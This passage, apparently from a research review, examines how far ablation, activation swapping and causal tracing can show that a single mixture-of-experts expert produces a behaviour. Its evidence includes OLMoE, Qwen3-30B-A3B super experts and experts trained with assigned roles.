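If removing expert 31 leaves the medical answer unchanged, another expert may have supplied the same information. Engmann and colleagues tested OLMoE one layer at a time, removing seven of the eight experts running in that layer. In the early and middle layers they tested, this lowered the probability of the correct next token by at most about 8% on average. The experts do matter as a group. In the small models of *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026), silencing all of them raised perplexity from about 34 to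 494 in one design and 847 in another.

Averages can also hide large effects on a small share of tokens. In OLMoE's last layer, removing seven experts barely affected the median token, but for one token in twenty the probability of the correct word fell by a factor of about 14 or more. If expert 31 is essential only for drug names, a test on ordinary medical prose could easily miss that.

Later layers can compensate too. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that when they removed one attention layer from a language model, another layer partly made up for it. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found the same for single attention heads in several models, though the repair was imperfect and noisy. According to *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026), earlier work traced part of the repair to layer normalisation. For example, a hidden state of length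 5 could be the sum of two contributions at right angles, with lengths 3 and 4. If researchers remove the contribution of length 3 and the model rescales the other to length 5, the remaining contribution grows by 25%. These studies removed attention layers or heads rather than experts, but the next layers would also rescale the hidden state after losing an expert.

A small effect therefore doesn't prove that expert 31 was idle in the original run. Measuring what its output adds directly to the final scores, before later layers can respond, would help to show whether it was idle or later layers compensated for its absence.

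A large effect can also be misleading if the intervention puts the model in an abnormal state. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many kinds of intervention push hidden states outside their normal range, which may be harmless or may badly distort the result. If one component of expert 31's output is normally between 4 and 6, replacing it with the average, 5, keeps the state closer to normal than setting it to zero. Comparing the effect with that of removing a matched expert from the same layer also addresses part of the problem, but the experiment that masked the "standing committee" had no such control.

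Swapping activations between texts needs a further control. Du and colleagues point out that weakening a model's confidence can look like a transfer of information. Suppose a model scores a correct step at −2 and an incorrect one at +2, where positive means "incorrect". If a swap between the two texts halves both scores, the correct step moves up to −1 and the incorrect step down to +1. Each score has moved towards the other step's label, even though the swap transferred nothing about correctness. They therefore tested the same text with routing from both a correct and an incorrect step. In eight of the nine models, swaps from unrelated problems also moved the verdict more than swaps within a pair.

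### When an expert produces the behaviour

The output can depend on an expert unrelated to the subject. Su, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, removed three of Qwen3-30B-A3B's 6,144 experts. The model's score on competition maths problems fell from 88% to 1.4%, and it repeated itself until it reached the length limit. Removing three random experts from the same layers left the score at 88%.

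The maths score alone doesn't show that these experts specialise in maths. Removing them also cut the model's coding score from 44% to zero, and the researchers identified the same experts whatever kind of text they used. These experts give the first token its unusually long hidden state, which later layers use as an attention sink. Without them, the first token lost about 90% of the attention it normally receives. The controls were good, and the model's maths does depend on these experts, but they support the whole model rather than produce its maths. If expert 31 were one of them, removing it would ruin medical answers along with everything else.

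In *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026), silencing one expert reduced the probability that a model would continue "The patient was diagnosed with a serious" with "brain" from 15.6% to 3.9%. This is good evidence that the prediction depended on that expert, but a claim that the expert produces medical language would also need tests on many medical and non-medical prompts. The medicine path that Athmaram and colleagues forced had no reliable effect, so promoting medical experts isn't always enough to produce medical words.

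Restoring a contribution gives stronger evidence than removing one. In *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026) gave models prompts such as "Virginia State Route 33 is located in". They added noise to the subject's tokens, which reduced the right answer's lead over a wrong one. They then restored parts of the computation from the run without noise.

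In the base version of Qwen3-30B-A3B, restoring the whole output of layer 44 raised the lead by 0.90. Restoring a single expert's contribution raised it by 0.46, while restoring one of the other experts that ran raised it by only about 0.02 on average. The single expert's advantage shrank but remained when the researchers scaled all the contributions to the same length. Using the same expert's contribution from a different fact didn't help at all, so the effect was specific to the fact.

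This result comes closer to the fourth claim than any of the removal tests, but the expert supplied only about half of the layer's effect, and the right answer never became the model's first choice. In Mixtral, the most promising single expert did worse than the other expert that ran. The two together did better than other pairs, so naming either expert alone would have been wrong. An equivalent test for expert 31 would damage a medical prompt and check whether that expert's contribution alone brings back the right drug or diagnosis.

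### Experts with assigned roles

Developers can try to avoid this uncertainty by assigning each expert a role before training. Kim and colleagues tested whether this makes explanations more faithful. In a model that reads two kinds of input, such as a screenshot and a wireframe of an app, one expert handles information found only in the first input, and another handles information found only in the second. A third handles information that both inputs share, and a fourth handles information that emerges only from combining them. Training enforces these roles by replacing one input with noise and checking which experts' outputs change.

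The table gives results for classifying app screens. As before, the scores compare the input features that an explanation picks with random ones, but here a higher score is better for sufficiency too. "Separation" means an extra training penalty on experts with similar internal representations.

| Training | Comprehensiveness gap | Sufficiency gap |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 16.5 | 13.5 |
| Roles only | 13.2 | 8.8 |
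| Separation only | 17.5 | 10.0 |
| Both | 29.1 | 16.2 |

Roles alone made both scores worse than in the plain mixture. Combining roles with separation gave the best scores, although they varied by more than 10 points between three training runs. Adding separation to a model with roles also improved both scores for predicting deaths from hospital records (from 3.3 to 8.8, and from 3.8 to 8.4) and for classifying films by genre. Separation also helped in a standard mixture without roles, so the roles may not be the main reason for the improvement.

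These scores test explanations that pick input features when all the experts are used together, so they don't test whether naming one expert is faithful. A separate experiment with artificial data comes closer, because the researchers knew which of the four experts should handle the data. With roles alone, that expert received between 16% and 31% of the weight, when an equal share would be 25%. The lowest figure was for the expert meant to combine inputs, on data that required combining them. Adding separation raised the range to 27–42%, so the right expert still had less than half the weight.
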